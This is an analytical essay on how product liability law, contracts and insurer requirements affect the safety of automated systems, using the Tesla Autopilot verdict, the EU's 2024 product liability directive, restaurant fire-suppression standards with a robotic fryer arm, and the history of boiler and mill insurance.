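Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total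 to about $172 million. A Florida bill to restrict liability for such systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

In a joint brief, the Chamber and the main US trade body for home, car and business insurers warn that the verdict will discourage safety features. They argue that Tesla offered one helpful technology and the jury punished it for not adding more. They also point out that braking for hazards outside the lane can make a car stop unnecessarily and cause a crash behind it. This is a fair objection to the braking claim, but it is weaker for the other two features. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a driver-monitoring camera and driver assistance that worked only on mapped highways since 2017, though few other cars had either feature. Electrek notes that the judge sanctioned Tesla for withholding crash data, so the case may be less relevant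 than it seems to makers that keep good records and share them.

Insurance would not have covered most of this verdict, because Florida, like some other states, does not let a company insure itself against punitive damages for its own misconduct. Tesla and its shareholders would therefore bear the $200 million in punitive damages, and insurance would not weaken the company's incentive to prevent injuries. The same rule would do little to deter a robot maker with $4 million in the bank, which could not pay even the compensatory damages.

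Most such cases never reach a verdict. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph, killing Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez and seriously injuring a brother in the passenger seat. The judge had allowed the family to argue that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms. Tesla has also won cases at trial, including two in California in 2023. Confidential settlements make underwriting harder because an insurer that was not involved can't find out how much a death of this kind costs.

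### Why fewer injuries may not mean cheaper insurance

An insurer's expected payout is the number of claims multiplied by their average cost, so if driverless cars injured 80% fewer people per mile but each claim cost five times as much, liability losses per mile would be the same. An underwriter warned in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (October 2026) that lower injury rates may not reduce what robotaxis cost their liability insurers in US courts. "Nuclear verdict" is the industry's term for a very large jury award, often above $10 million.

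The fear has some basis. The same month, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported that a Dallas County judge had confirmed a $604 million verdict against C.H. Robinson, a freight broker. A robotaxi also has no driver to share the blame, though another motorist or a pedestrian might. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, which reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million.

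Fewer crashes alone don't settle how insurers should price automated driving. Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's data promising but narrow. NAMIC, a trade body for mutual insurers, wanted credible figures on repair costs and on the causes and severity of losses before insurers priced automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

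High verdicts make avoiding each crash more valuable to an operator, provided that the operator or its insurer can pay. But one award can outweigh years of good driving, so a small fleet's premium may depend more on an underwriter's view of juries than on anything the fleet does.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Both laws make manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, but the new one was written with software in mind. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, as many summaries still do, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date a day earlier. The 1985 rules still apply to a robot arm sold before then, unless a later change, possibly a software update, is substantial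 enough for the arm to count as a new product.

Software is now a product in its own right, whether it runs on the robot arm or on a distant server. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The supplier of a defective model can therefore be liable alongside the maker that built it into the arm. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an AI product under its own brand is also liable, so a restaurant chain should consider that risk before putting its own name on the robot.

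A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A maker remains responsible while it controls the software, so it can't escape liability by showing that the arm was safe on delivery if a later update made it dangerous, or if the maker failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software developer's guide for small firms, lists missing security updates among the main new risks. If the maker supplied a safety update and the restaurant never installed it, the maker may avoid liability.

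The rules on evidence could matter more than any of this to the scalded customer, who knows that oil came over the counter but not why. If the customer presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. The maker may also have to organise the material so that an outsider can follow it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

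The court must presume that the arm was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the arm did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause such injuries. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

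These rules shift costs to the product liability premiums of makers, importers and model suppliers. They also give makers a reason to keep good logs, since a firm that can't explain what its robot did will struggle to rebut a claim. A maker whose defect contributed to an accident owes the victim full compensation even if somebody else was also at fault, and must then pursue the other party for its share. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the whole compensatory award in *Benavides* instead of a third of it. European courts, however, usually award much less for injuries and rarely award punitive damages.

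The directive gives the restaurant far less protection after the fire. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover property used exclusively for business. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) notes that the directive does cover property with mixed private and professional use. A tenant living above the restaurant could claim for burnt furniture, but the restaurant and its property insurer would have to rely on contracts or ordinary national law.

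### Will it change much?

According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the directive will probably bring more claims. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor who examined AI liability for the European Parliament in 2025, doubted that it would change much. The victim must still bring a technical and expensive lawsuit over a defect, and the maker still has defences. The development-risk defence, for example, excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Bertolini preferred to place strict liability for high-risk AI systems on a single operator whom the victim could easily identify.

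Bertolini may be too doubtful about cases of serious burns. A badly injured person has enough at stake to justify a lawsuit, and an arm that throws oil at a customer is close to an obvious malfunction in the directive's sense. But for a minor scald, an expert could easily cost more than the compensation, and the presumptions won't help much if nobody sues. Insurers will not know who is right until claims arrive, which may take years because the rules apply only to new products.

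The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and many countries are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and the three furthest along, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky wrote that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, a customer there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private maker, though courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

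National versions will differ in some respects. Finland, for example, will not allow the development-risk defence, so an insurer covering a maker of learning robots there takes on the risk of defects that nobody could have found beforehand.

The European Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk AI systems and prove that a firm's carelessness caused the harm, which could have mattered in a suit against a restaurant or an integrator. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, October 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026)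 reported that lawmakers were split on the idea. For now, claims against careless operators depend on each country's law, and so do the operators' premiums.

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the old European directive. A British claimant can hold the maker strictly liable but doesn't get the new presumptions, and it is unclear whether software alone is a product. The Law Commission began a review in 2025. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so the same robot arm could soon fall under different liability rules in Belfast and Liverpool.

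### How contracts move the loss

Firms can shift much of this liability among themselves by contract. A software supplier's contract commonly caps its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. For a fryer arm that costs $5,000 a month, the cap would be $60,000. If the arm caused a $200,000 fire, a restaurant that had agreed to this cap could recover at most $60,000 from the arm's maker. The restaurant's property insurer could recover no more, because an insurer that sues to recover what it paid has only the rights its customer had. The restaurant and its insurer would bear at least $140,000 of the loss, which would affect the restaurant's premium instead of the maker's.

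The mismatch can be greater further up the supply chain. Suppose the maker pays a model supplier $20,000 a year on similar terms, and an error in the model injures a customer, who wins $1 million from the maker. The maker can pass on only $20,000, or 2% of the award, even if the fault lay entirely in the model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how vendors' liability caps push the remaining risk down to businesses that deploy AI, and from them to consumers.

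A cap binds only the firms that agreed to it. The scalded customer never signed the restaurant's contract, so she can sue the maker for the full amount. The EU directive forbids makers from using contract terms to limit what they owe injured people. British law also stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and allows many other standard caps only if they are reasonable.

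An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another firm's liability, works in the other direction. A maker may ask a restaurant for one as a condition of supplying the arm. If a burned cook then sues the maker, the maker can recover what it pays from the restaurant, even though the cook could not have sued the restaurant directly. Many US states recognise this as a way around the protection that workers' compensation gives employers. The restaurant would normally claim on its general liability policy, because the standard workers' compensation policy excludes liability that the employer took on by contract. A restaurant owner could easily sign such a clause without realising its effects.

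In theory, a contract that makes restaurants bear the loss needn't make machines less safe, as long as restaurants or their insurers know which arm is safer. Restaurants should then pay more for an arm that causes fewer fires, and the maker should respond. But neither restaurants nor their insurers have many accidents to go on. A maker that bears its own losses has a reason to fix a fault as soon as its engineers see it in the logs, so a restaurant's insurer might reasonably object to a low cap on the maker's liability, or charge for it. Reed Smith advises companies to check which party their contracts make responsible for safety and security updates, and to review their insurance at the same time.

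Some members of the US Congress support the SAFE AI Act, which would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If it became law and covered models inside robots, the developer's insurer would have a direct reason to care how a robotic fryer arm behaves.

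### Does liability make products safer?

Economists have studied liability's effect on innovation more closely than its effect on injuries. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared US manufacturers that faced different liability costs. Higher costs went with more research on new products when costs were low to moderate, and with less when they were very high. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning goods to avoid design-defect claims. But the firms and industries also differed in other ways, and Viscusi and Moore did not measure whether the new products injured fewer people.

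*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses evidence that is closer to an experiment. Vitek, a small maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. Suppliers then became wary of selling materials for any permanent implant. The paper compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patenting fell by about 36% relative to patenting of other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of such materials.

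Robot makers could face the same problem. If a robot maker with a few million dollars in cash can't pay an injured person, that person's lawyer will look for somebody who can. A large AI company that sold the maker its model would then be in much the same position as DuPont was. The AI company might respond by testing its model near hot oil, which would be a good outcome, or by refusing to sell to kitchens. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean more injuries, but when a supplier leaves the market, robot makers lose its expertise.

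Polinsky and Shavell (2009), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubted that product liability makes widely sold goods much safer. They argued that reputation and regulation already encourage makers to be careful, and that lawsuits are expensive. They cited studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found little sign that liability had improved safety. Goldberg and Zipursky defended product liability in a reply, arguing in part that injured people are entitled to hold a maker to account whatever the effect on accident rates.

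The case against liability is weaker for fryer arms than for cars. Fryer arms are rare, so buyers can learn little from their reputation, which helps the cooks who work beside them even less. A lawsuit may be the first time anyone outside the company sees the robot's logs.

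## What do insurers already require of commercial kitchens?

Many property insurers refuse ordinary fire cover to a restaurant with deep fryers unless its extinguishing system has passed a test called UL 300. The test was developed by UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, which tests and certifies products. An inspector can confirm much of what the insurer needs by reading a label and a dated service tag, so checking costs little. Commercial kitchens therefore show how insurance can depend on a certified device, and a few kitchens now have a robot working beneath the extinguishing system.

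### Why the older systems stopped working

*60 Years of Commercial Kitchen Fire Suppression* (Griffin and Morgan, 2014) traces the first dry chemical systems to the late 1950s. These sprayed powder on the fire to cut off its oxygen. In the late 1970s, a growing fast-food chain noticed that its fryer fires often reignited after the powder ran out. The powder hadn't cooled the oil enough, and the boiling oil broke up the layer on top. If the burner was still on, it also kept heating the oil.

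Restaurants then made the problem worse by changing what they fried in. EMC Insurance explains that health concerns led kitchens to replace lard, which catches fire by itself at 550–600°F, with vegetable oil, which does so at about 685°F. Vegetable oil is therefore harder to ignite, but once it is burning, the suppression system has to remove more heat before the fire will stay out. According to EMC, vegetable oil also forms less of the soapy layer that helped smother lard fires. Newer fryers were also better insulated, so they heated faster and cooled more slowly.

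UL published its new test in 1992, and the test took effect on 21 November 1994. None of the dry chemical systems then on sale met it, and manufacturers had to modify all their wet chemical systems.

### How a wet chemical system puts out a fryer fire

In a typical system, a metal link in the hood melts and releases a cable under tension. This opens a cylinder, and nozzles spray a solution of potassium salts over the fryer and into the hood and duct. The solution reacts with hot fat to make a soapy foam, which covers the oil and cools it enough to keep it from reigniting. The system also cuts off the fryer's gas or electricity, because a burner left on could reheat the oil.

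The fusible link can take a minute or more to melt, so *Restaurant Fire Protection* (Fire Equipment Manufacturers' Association, 2021) advises staff to pull the manual handle first rather than reach for a portable extinguisher.

Under the old test, the laboratory set fire to oil in a metal pan built to imitate a fryer, with the heat turned off, and let it burn for one minute. UL 300 uses a real commercial fryer, leaves the heat on and lets the oil burn for two minutes. The system must then put the fire out completely, and the oil must not reignite for 20 minutes or until it has cooled to at least 60°F below the temperature at which it caught fire, whichever takes longer. A system also fails if it throws burning grease out of the fryer. To pass, manufacturers needed an average of about five times as much extinguishing agent for fryers.

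The association reports that dry chemical can put out the test fire but that the oil is likely to reignite. Its members sell the replacement systems, so outside evidence is useful. NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, tested a hood-mounted dry chemical system on oil fires in a home-kitchen setting, and the system failed every time. That result is more worrying for commercial fryers, which hold much more oil than a home stove.

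A fire-suppression system's UL 300 listing covers only particular nozzles in particular positions over particular types of appliance, and some listings apply to only one make and model of fryer. A system can lose its listing after installation if nobody maintains it properly or if the manufacturer stops supplying the parts.

### Who requires what

UL 300 is a laboratory test, and UL cannot require restaurants to buy equipment that passes it. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a non-profit, writes the standards for using the tested equipment. NFPA 96 covers the kitchen's whole ventilation and fire protection, including hoods, ducts and cleaning. NFPA 17A covers the installation and upkeep of wet chemical systems. These standards become law only where a state or city adopts them in its fire code.

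The law varies from place to place, especially for old systems. Around 2013, a contributor to FSR, a restaurant trade magazine, counted six states that required every restaurant to have a UL 300 system by a set date. Another 35 required one when the owner changed or moved the cooking equipment or could no longer maintain the old system, and nine had no statewide rule. Some of these rules have probably changed since then.

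California required existing chemical systems to comply with UL 300 by their second service after 1 January 2008, which in practice meant by the end of that year, according to the California Office of the State Fire Marshal's *UL 300 Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Commercial Cooking Protection* (2009). Insurers helped draft the rule.

Insurers also help write the national standard. The committee's roster includes Society Insurance, QBE and Liberty Mutual (NFPA, 2025). Society proposed rules for meat smokers, and the committee set up a group to work on them. In the first draft of its revisions, NFPA (2024) explained that local officials had been treating meat smokers as ordinary ovens, not as equipment that burns solid fuel, and that grease and creosote fires had followed. An insurer that repeatedly sees the same kind of claim can try to change the rules for every kitchen, including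 those it doesn't insure. Restaurants seem to have less influence, since the committee's minutes record a wish for more members from their industry.

### What the inspector looks for

Insurers add their own checks to the legal ones. The table draws on safety guides from the insurers Nationwide, Zurich and AmTrust (*Commercial Cooking Fire Safety*, 2024). It also draws on *Commercial Cooking Operations*, in which the claims firm Adjusters International describes what insurance inspectors check.

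| Item | What the guides ask for |
|---|---|
| Extinguishing system | UL 300 compliance, with professional service every six months |
| Fuel and power | Automatic shut-off when the system discharges, with a manual reset |
| Fryer thermostat | A separate control that cuts the heat if the oil passes 475°F |
| Fryer spacing | 16 inches from open flames (18 in Nationwide's guide), or an 8-inch metal barrier |
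| Hood and ducts | Cleaning at least every six months, or every three for heavy frying or 24-hour kitchens; AmTrust bases cleaning on inspections |
| Manual handle | On the way out of the kitchen, where staff can reach it |
| Portable extinguisher | Class K, the type made for cooking oil, within 30 feet |
| Monthly check by the owner | No damage or blocked controls, and no appliance moved, modified or replaced |

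Most of these requirements repeat NFPA 96. The main difference is that insurers ask for proof, and they do so everywhere, including places where the fire code exempts old systems.

These guides are advice, and Zurich's states that it does not change any policy. A recommendation becomes binding when the insurer makes it a condition of cover, usually through the protective safeguards endorsement. British insurers work in a similar way but use different certificates. Marsh Commercial's *Top three insurer requirements for fire suppression systems* (2022) tells restaurants to expect insurers to ask for a system approved under the British standard LPS 1223 and for an accredited installer. The insurer may also want to approve the system's specification.

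Nearly everything in the table is a physical object or a dated record. An inspector can measure a 16-inch gap in seconds, but after an afternoon in the kitchen might still not know whether the cooks leave oil unattended.

### What happens to a kitchen without one

Insureon, an insurance broker, says the requirement for a UL 300 system depends on the insurer, so a restaurant without one may still find cover. According to the FSR article, most ordinary insurers insist on one. A restaurant they turn away may have to use the surplus lines market, where specialist insurers cover risks that ordinary ones decline.

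The same article puts surplus lines premiums 30 to 300 percent above ordinary ones. Koorsen (2013), a fire-equipment company, gives the same range. Neither cites any data. Nationwide warns that an old system can make insurance expensive and refers readers to the FSR article. The figure is best treated as an industry claim. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how much the missing system adds to the premium, because restaurants in the surplus lines market often have other problems too.

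If the range is right, though, the incentive is strong. With a hypothetical premium of $10,000, the restaurant would pay an extra $3,000 to $30,000 a year. One Massachusetts restaurant was quoted $3,695 for a new system in 2005. At that price, the system would pay for itself in about 15 months at the low end of the range and in less than seven weeks at the high end.

That restaurant was the French King, the earlier example of a safeguards condition, whose claim for a $291,000 fire was rejected. The owners had put off the work for years, according to the appeal judgment, *French King Realty Inc. vs. Interstate Fire and Casualty Company* (2011). One insurer dropped the restaurant in April 2002 because it had a dry system, a type the manufacturer had stopped supporting two months before. A service company quoted $3,250 for a replacement in 2003 and marked the old system as non-compliant in 2004.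 Interstate nevertheless sold the restaurant a policy in April 2005. The application disclosed why the earlier insurer had left, but it also stated that an "Ansul System", a well-known brand, was in place. In June, four months before the fire, the building inspector warned the manager that the restaurant could not renew its licences the following January unless the system was fixed.

The policy required the restaurant to "maintain" its system. Judge Fecteau found this ambiguous, because it could mean only having a system in place, and interpreted the word in the restaurant's favour. The restaurant still lost under two exclusions, because it knew the system was impaired and didn't tell Interstate, and because it failed to keep the system in complete working order. It also had to return the money Interstate had advanced.

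FSR magazine describes what appears to be the same case as a ruling that failure to install a UL 300 system justified the insurer's refusal to pay. The court's actual reasons were narrower, and an owner who knew of no problem might have had a better chance of being paid. Insurance also did little for safety in this case. One insurer's refusal to provide coverage did not get the system replaced, because another insurer was willing to sell a policy. The fire code had not gotten it replaced by the time of the fire either. The second insurer's conditions saved it money after the fire but didn't prevent the damage.

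### Did kitchen fires become less harmful?

The available figures suggest that restaurant fires and the resulting injuries and deaths have declined. Zurich cites NFPA estimates of 7,670 restaurant fires a year between 1999 and 2002, causing $153 million in direct damage annually, or about $20,000 per fire. The FSR article cites a later US Fire Administration average of 5,900 fires a year, 23% fewer. It also reports that injuries fell from 113 in 2000–2004 to 73 in 2007–2009, and deaths from three to none. The article presents these as totals for each period, but they are probably yearly averages, because Zurich's guide gives 108 injuries for 2002 alone.

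We can't learn much about UL 300's effect from these numbers. They come from different organisations, which may count fires differently, and they all begin more than four years after the test took effect. An extinguishing system doesn't stop a fire from starting, so the damage per fryer fire, or the share of fryer fires that spread beyond the fryer, would be a better measure than the number of fires. Cooking equipment accounts for only 57% of restaurant fires in the figures Nationwide uses, so changes in smoking or wiring could also have affected the total.

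None of these sources separates the effect of insurers from that of fire codes, which would be hard to do because insurers help write the codes and base their own requirements on them. A researcher could compare fryer-fire losses in states with no rule for old systems, where most of the pressure came from insurers, with losses in California before and after 2008. If losses had already fallen as much in the states without a rule, that would be fairly good evidence that insurers had made a difference. Good laboratory evidence makes it reasonable to believe that UL 300 systems limit damage, but without such a comparison it is not reasonable to credit insurers with any particular share of the improvement.

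### Adding a robot

In March 2026 Fast Casual reported that Miso's Flippy was working in restaurants in seven US states, and named White Castle, Jack in the Box and Wing Zone among its users. Flippy has certificates, and Slawsky (2026) reported that Crave Robotics had also obtained them for its food kiosks from UL Solutions, NSF International and a vending trade association, all within six months. Universities, hospitals and airports increasingly ask for such certificates before considering a machine. For now, these buyers may be pushing robot makers towards certification more than insurers are.

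According to Miso Robotics' *Meet Flippy Fry Station*, Flippy's electrical safety approval is under UL 763, a standard for motor-driven food machines. UL 763 covers the robot's own electrical and fire safety, not whether an extinguishing system can put out a fryer fire with a robot arm in the way. An owner could easily confuse the robot's certificate with the extinguishing system's, since both carry UL's name. Miso's page says that Flippy fits under the hood and over the fryer but doesn't mention the extinguishing system.

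Several existing rules not written for robots could apply to the arm. According to the testing company Intertek, a clause in NFPA 96 requires a kitchen to bring its existing extinguishing system into compliance when it changes its cooking oil, or replaces or repositions its cooking equipment. The clause may not apply if the fryers stay where they are. The fire-equipment trade group's *Recommended Practice on Upgrading Restaurant Cooking Area Fire Protection Systems* (2021) is broader, and recommends an upgrade after any change to the original installation of appliances and hoods in the protected area. Miso Robotics advertises the latest Flippy as needing "No remodeling. No permits." That may be true of the building work, but a local fire official could still want to inspect the extinguishing system's nozzles.

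NFPA 96 also restricts electrical equipment around the hood. According to Nationwide's summary, the standard prohibits motors and wiring in the path of the exhaust vapours. A robot arm has both, so an inspector could reasonably ask where they are and whether the maker's certificate covers exposure to grease and heat.

A busier fryer may need its ducts cleaned more often. Miso says the new Flippy can process up to 120 baskets an hour, twice as many as a human cook. A restaurant that uses it to sell more fried food will produce more grease vapour, and could need cleaning every three months instead of every six. More frequent cleaning is probably the easiest robot-related condition for an insurer to add, because the rule already exists and the robot counts the baskets.

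A kiosk may use a cooking unit that doesn't need a grease hood. The San Francisco Department of Building Inspection's *Commercial Kitchen Cooking Equipment Listing and Fire Extinguishing* (2026) distinguishes two UL categories of these units, one with built-in fire suppression and one that needs a separate system. An insurer would need to know which category the kiosk's unit belongs to, and the word "certified" on a brochure wouldn't show that.

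Other conditions are plausible but undocumented, most obviously a check that the arm can't block the spray. The design manual for Ansul's R-102 system specifies nozzle positions for each appliance, and an arm or a raised basket over the oil could shield part of the surface. The risk depends on where the arm stops when the alarm goes off. An insurer could ask the maker to test the spray with the arm in its worst position, or to make the arm move clear before the spray starts. Griffin and Morgan describe systems with overlapping nozzles, which let a kitchen rearrange its appliances without moving the pipes. These might work better around an arm, but they would still need testing.

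California's code requires a person to reset a fryer's gas or electricity by hand after the fire-suppression system discharges and shuts it off. Miso advertises that its Flippy robot connects to existing fryers and has a "self-healing" function to keep it running. There is no evidence that this function could turn a fryer back on after a fire, but an insurer would want written confirmation that it can't. The code requires the shut-off for cooking equipment but doesn't mention a robot beside it, so a robot arm could in principle keep moving baskets through burning oil.

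Staffing matters too, because the system starts fastest when somebody pulls the handle. If the robot lets the cook work at the other end of the kitchen, a fire may burn longer before anyone notices. But the robot already has cameras over the fryer, and a maker could program them to detect smoke and raise the alarm. Nobody seems to have published a test of either effect.

The Nationwide, Zurich and AmTrust guides contain no conditions for cooking robots. NFPA's first-draft revisions for the 2027 edition of its kitchen standard contain none either. ANSI's *NFPA 96-2027* catalogue page now lists that edition as the most recent. Miso tells buyers that its robot Flippy can lower their workers' compensation costs, but its product page names no insurer that offers a discount.

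When an owner installs a robot arm, the company that already services the extinguishing system can inspect the nozzles and test the shut-off with the arm in place, and the owner can send its report to the insurer. This would cost little more than a routine service visit. Sending the report would also help with the problem that defeated the French King, because an owner who learns that the arm obstructs a nozzle and doesn't tell the insurer could lose cover for the next fire.

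## What did insurers do about boilers, factory fires, cars and reactors?

The laboratory that wrote the UL 300 kitchen test opened in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. By then American insurers had been inspecting factories for almost 60 years and steam boilers for nearly 30. They later took an interest in cars, anaesthesia and nuclear reactors. All of these became safer, but engineers, doctors and governments were working on the same dangers, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. To judge their contribution, it helps to know what insurers could see and whether accidents were already becoming rarer.

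### Boilers

Factories ran steam boilers beside their workers, often without understanding how the boilers could fail. A robot working at a fryer poses much the same problem.

Boiler insurance grew out of inspection. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916), Fitch traces it to a disastrous explosion in England in 1854. The next year, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but paid nothing if one blew up. In 1859 another company combined inspection with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started doing the same in the United States in 1866 and had no American competitor for 17 years. By April 1869 it had 2,500 boilers in its care, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*.

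Hartford's first customers paid 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30. In an early form of feature rating, the rate rose with steam pressure. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 at 80 pounds per square inch, and up to $60 at higher pressures. By Fitch's time, boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. Fitch warned that if an insurer cut this spending, its claims would probably rise by much more than it saved.

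Inspectors could find many of the faults that made boilers explode. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* sorts 1,046 explosions, which killed 4,076 people, by apparent cause. The right-hand column is a rough judgment of what an inspector could have found.

| Cause | Explosions | Could an inspector find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion, deteriorated plates or rivets | 145 | Usually |
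| Too much pressure, often from a wedged or overweighted safety valve | 137 | Only if the valve was like that during the visit |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 | Usually |
| Collapse of internal tubes, mostly because they were too weak | 119 | Often, from their dimensions |
| Low water, scale on the plates, or bad installation | 114 | Scale and installation, but not next week's water level |
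| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 | No |
| Unknown | 397 | |

About 60% of the explosions with a known cause came from worn, badly built or weak boilers, and such faults remain between inspections. Most of the others depended at least partly on staff behaviour. Marten was chief engineer of a boiler insurer, so he had a commercial reason to favour causes that inspectors could find, but he also admitted that many of the recorded causes were probably wrong.

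Fitch reproduces inspection results from Hartford's magazine. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects and classed about 184,000 as dangerous. In 1915 alone, they found 453 dangerously overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers without a pressure gauge. Nobody knows how many of these boilers would have exploded, but finding the defects was plainly worthwhile.

Hartford also gave advice based on what it saw across many plants. In 1890 it warned about alarms that blew the same whistle for too much water as for too little. One superintendent had stopped worrying about the whistle after repeatedly running to the boiler room and finding nothing seriously wrong. Hartford recommended removing the high-water float, so that the whistle would always mean danger. Kitchen staff could likewise learn to ignore a robot's safety stops if it halts for every passing shadow.

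Some boiler faults were invisible. In 1897 American Machinist described a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual pressure. The explosion killed Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

### Did boiler explosions become rarer?

The recorded number of boiler explosions rose during Hartford's first decades. The company, now called HSB, says there was almost one explosion every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 a year. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives Hartford's count for 1880 as 170 explosions, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. The engineering handbook *Steam* reports 198 explosions in 1887 and says many others probably went unrecorded.

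But there were also far more boilers. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the number in the United States at about 100,000 in 1890. Typical pressures had risen from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch since 1850. If as many boilers exploded in 1890 as in 1887, about one boiler in 500 exploded that year. Without a comparable figure for the 1850s, we can't tell whether the risk per boiler had fallen.

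A raw count of steamboat explosions can be misleading because it ignores growth in traffic. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates both explosions and traffic on the western rivers. Its figures imply four explosions in 1825 and six in 1860, but passengers and crew together travelled about 55 times as far in 1860.

| Period | Average yearly explosions per million person-miles |
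|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 0.044 |
| 1848–1852 | 0.008 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.002 |

The rate fell by about 80% before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852, and by roughly another 70% afterwards, all before anyone sold boiler insurance in the United States. Langlois and colleagues point to better gauges, stronger boiler ends and a pump that kept the boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked. They suggest that government research on boilers may have improved safety more than government rules did. Factory boilers would probably have improved without Hartford too, although factory owners, unlike boat owners, didn't have to worry about losing passengers.

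Insurance also left gaps. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, and Fitch partly blamed poor care. Inspecting a lone boiler in the countryside cost more than inspecting one in a row of ten. Insurance was therefore likely to cost more at some of the sites that needed inspection most, and owners did not have to buy it. In November 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for inspections enforced by law.

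Massachusetts regulated boilers only after a disaster. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton on 20 March 1905. (ASME's histories give the date as 10 March.) The old backup boiler shot through three floors and the roof, and the explosion and fire killed 58 people. The state then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its regulations in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. ASME says the first edition of its own code, a 114-page document that states could adopt as law, followed in 1915.

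Engineers generally attribute the Brockton explosion to a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. A museum curator explained in Farm Collector that such cracks grow slowly and that tapping the boiler with a hammer doesn't reveal them. The ASME code restricted this type of joint. The safety of boilers with a safer joint no longer depended on an inspector finding such cracks.

Most railway locomotive boilers were uninsured, yet Fitch reports a noticeable drop in locomotive explosions after the federal government began to control their design and inspection. This is based on only a year or two of data, but it suggests that a regulator could do much of the safety work that an insurer does. Hartford had shown for decades that regular inspection was practical, and the "Hartford Standards" were already a common specification for new boilers. Its inspectors almost certainly prevented some explosions,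 though we can't tell how many from national figures.

### Factory fires

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked for a lower premium because he had equipped his mill to resist fire. His insurers, who charged good and bad mills the same rate, refused. Allen and other owners then started a mutual insurer. That insurer and later mutuals inspected mills before accepting them and returned unspent premiums to members. A careful owner could therefore get most of the benefit of having fewer fires, while ordinary insurers were left with the worse mills.

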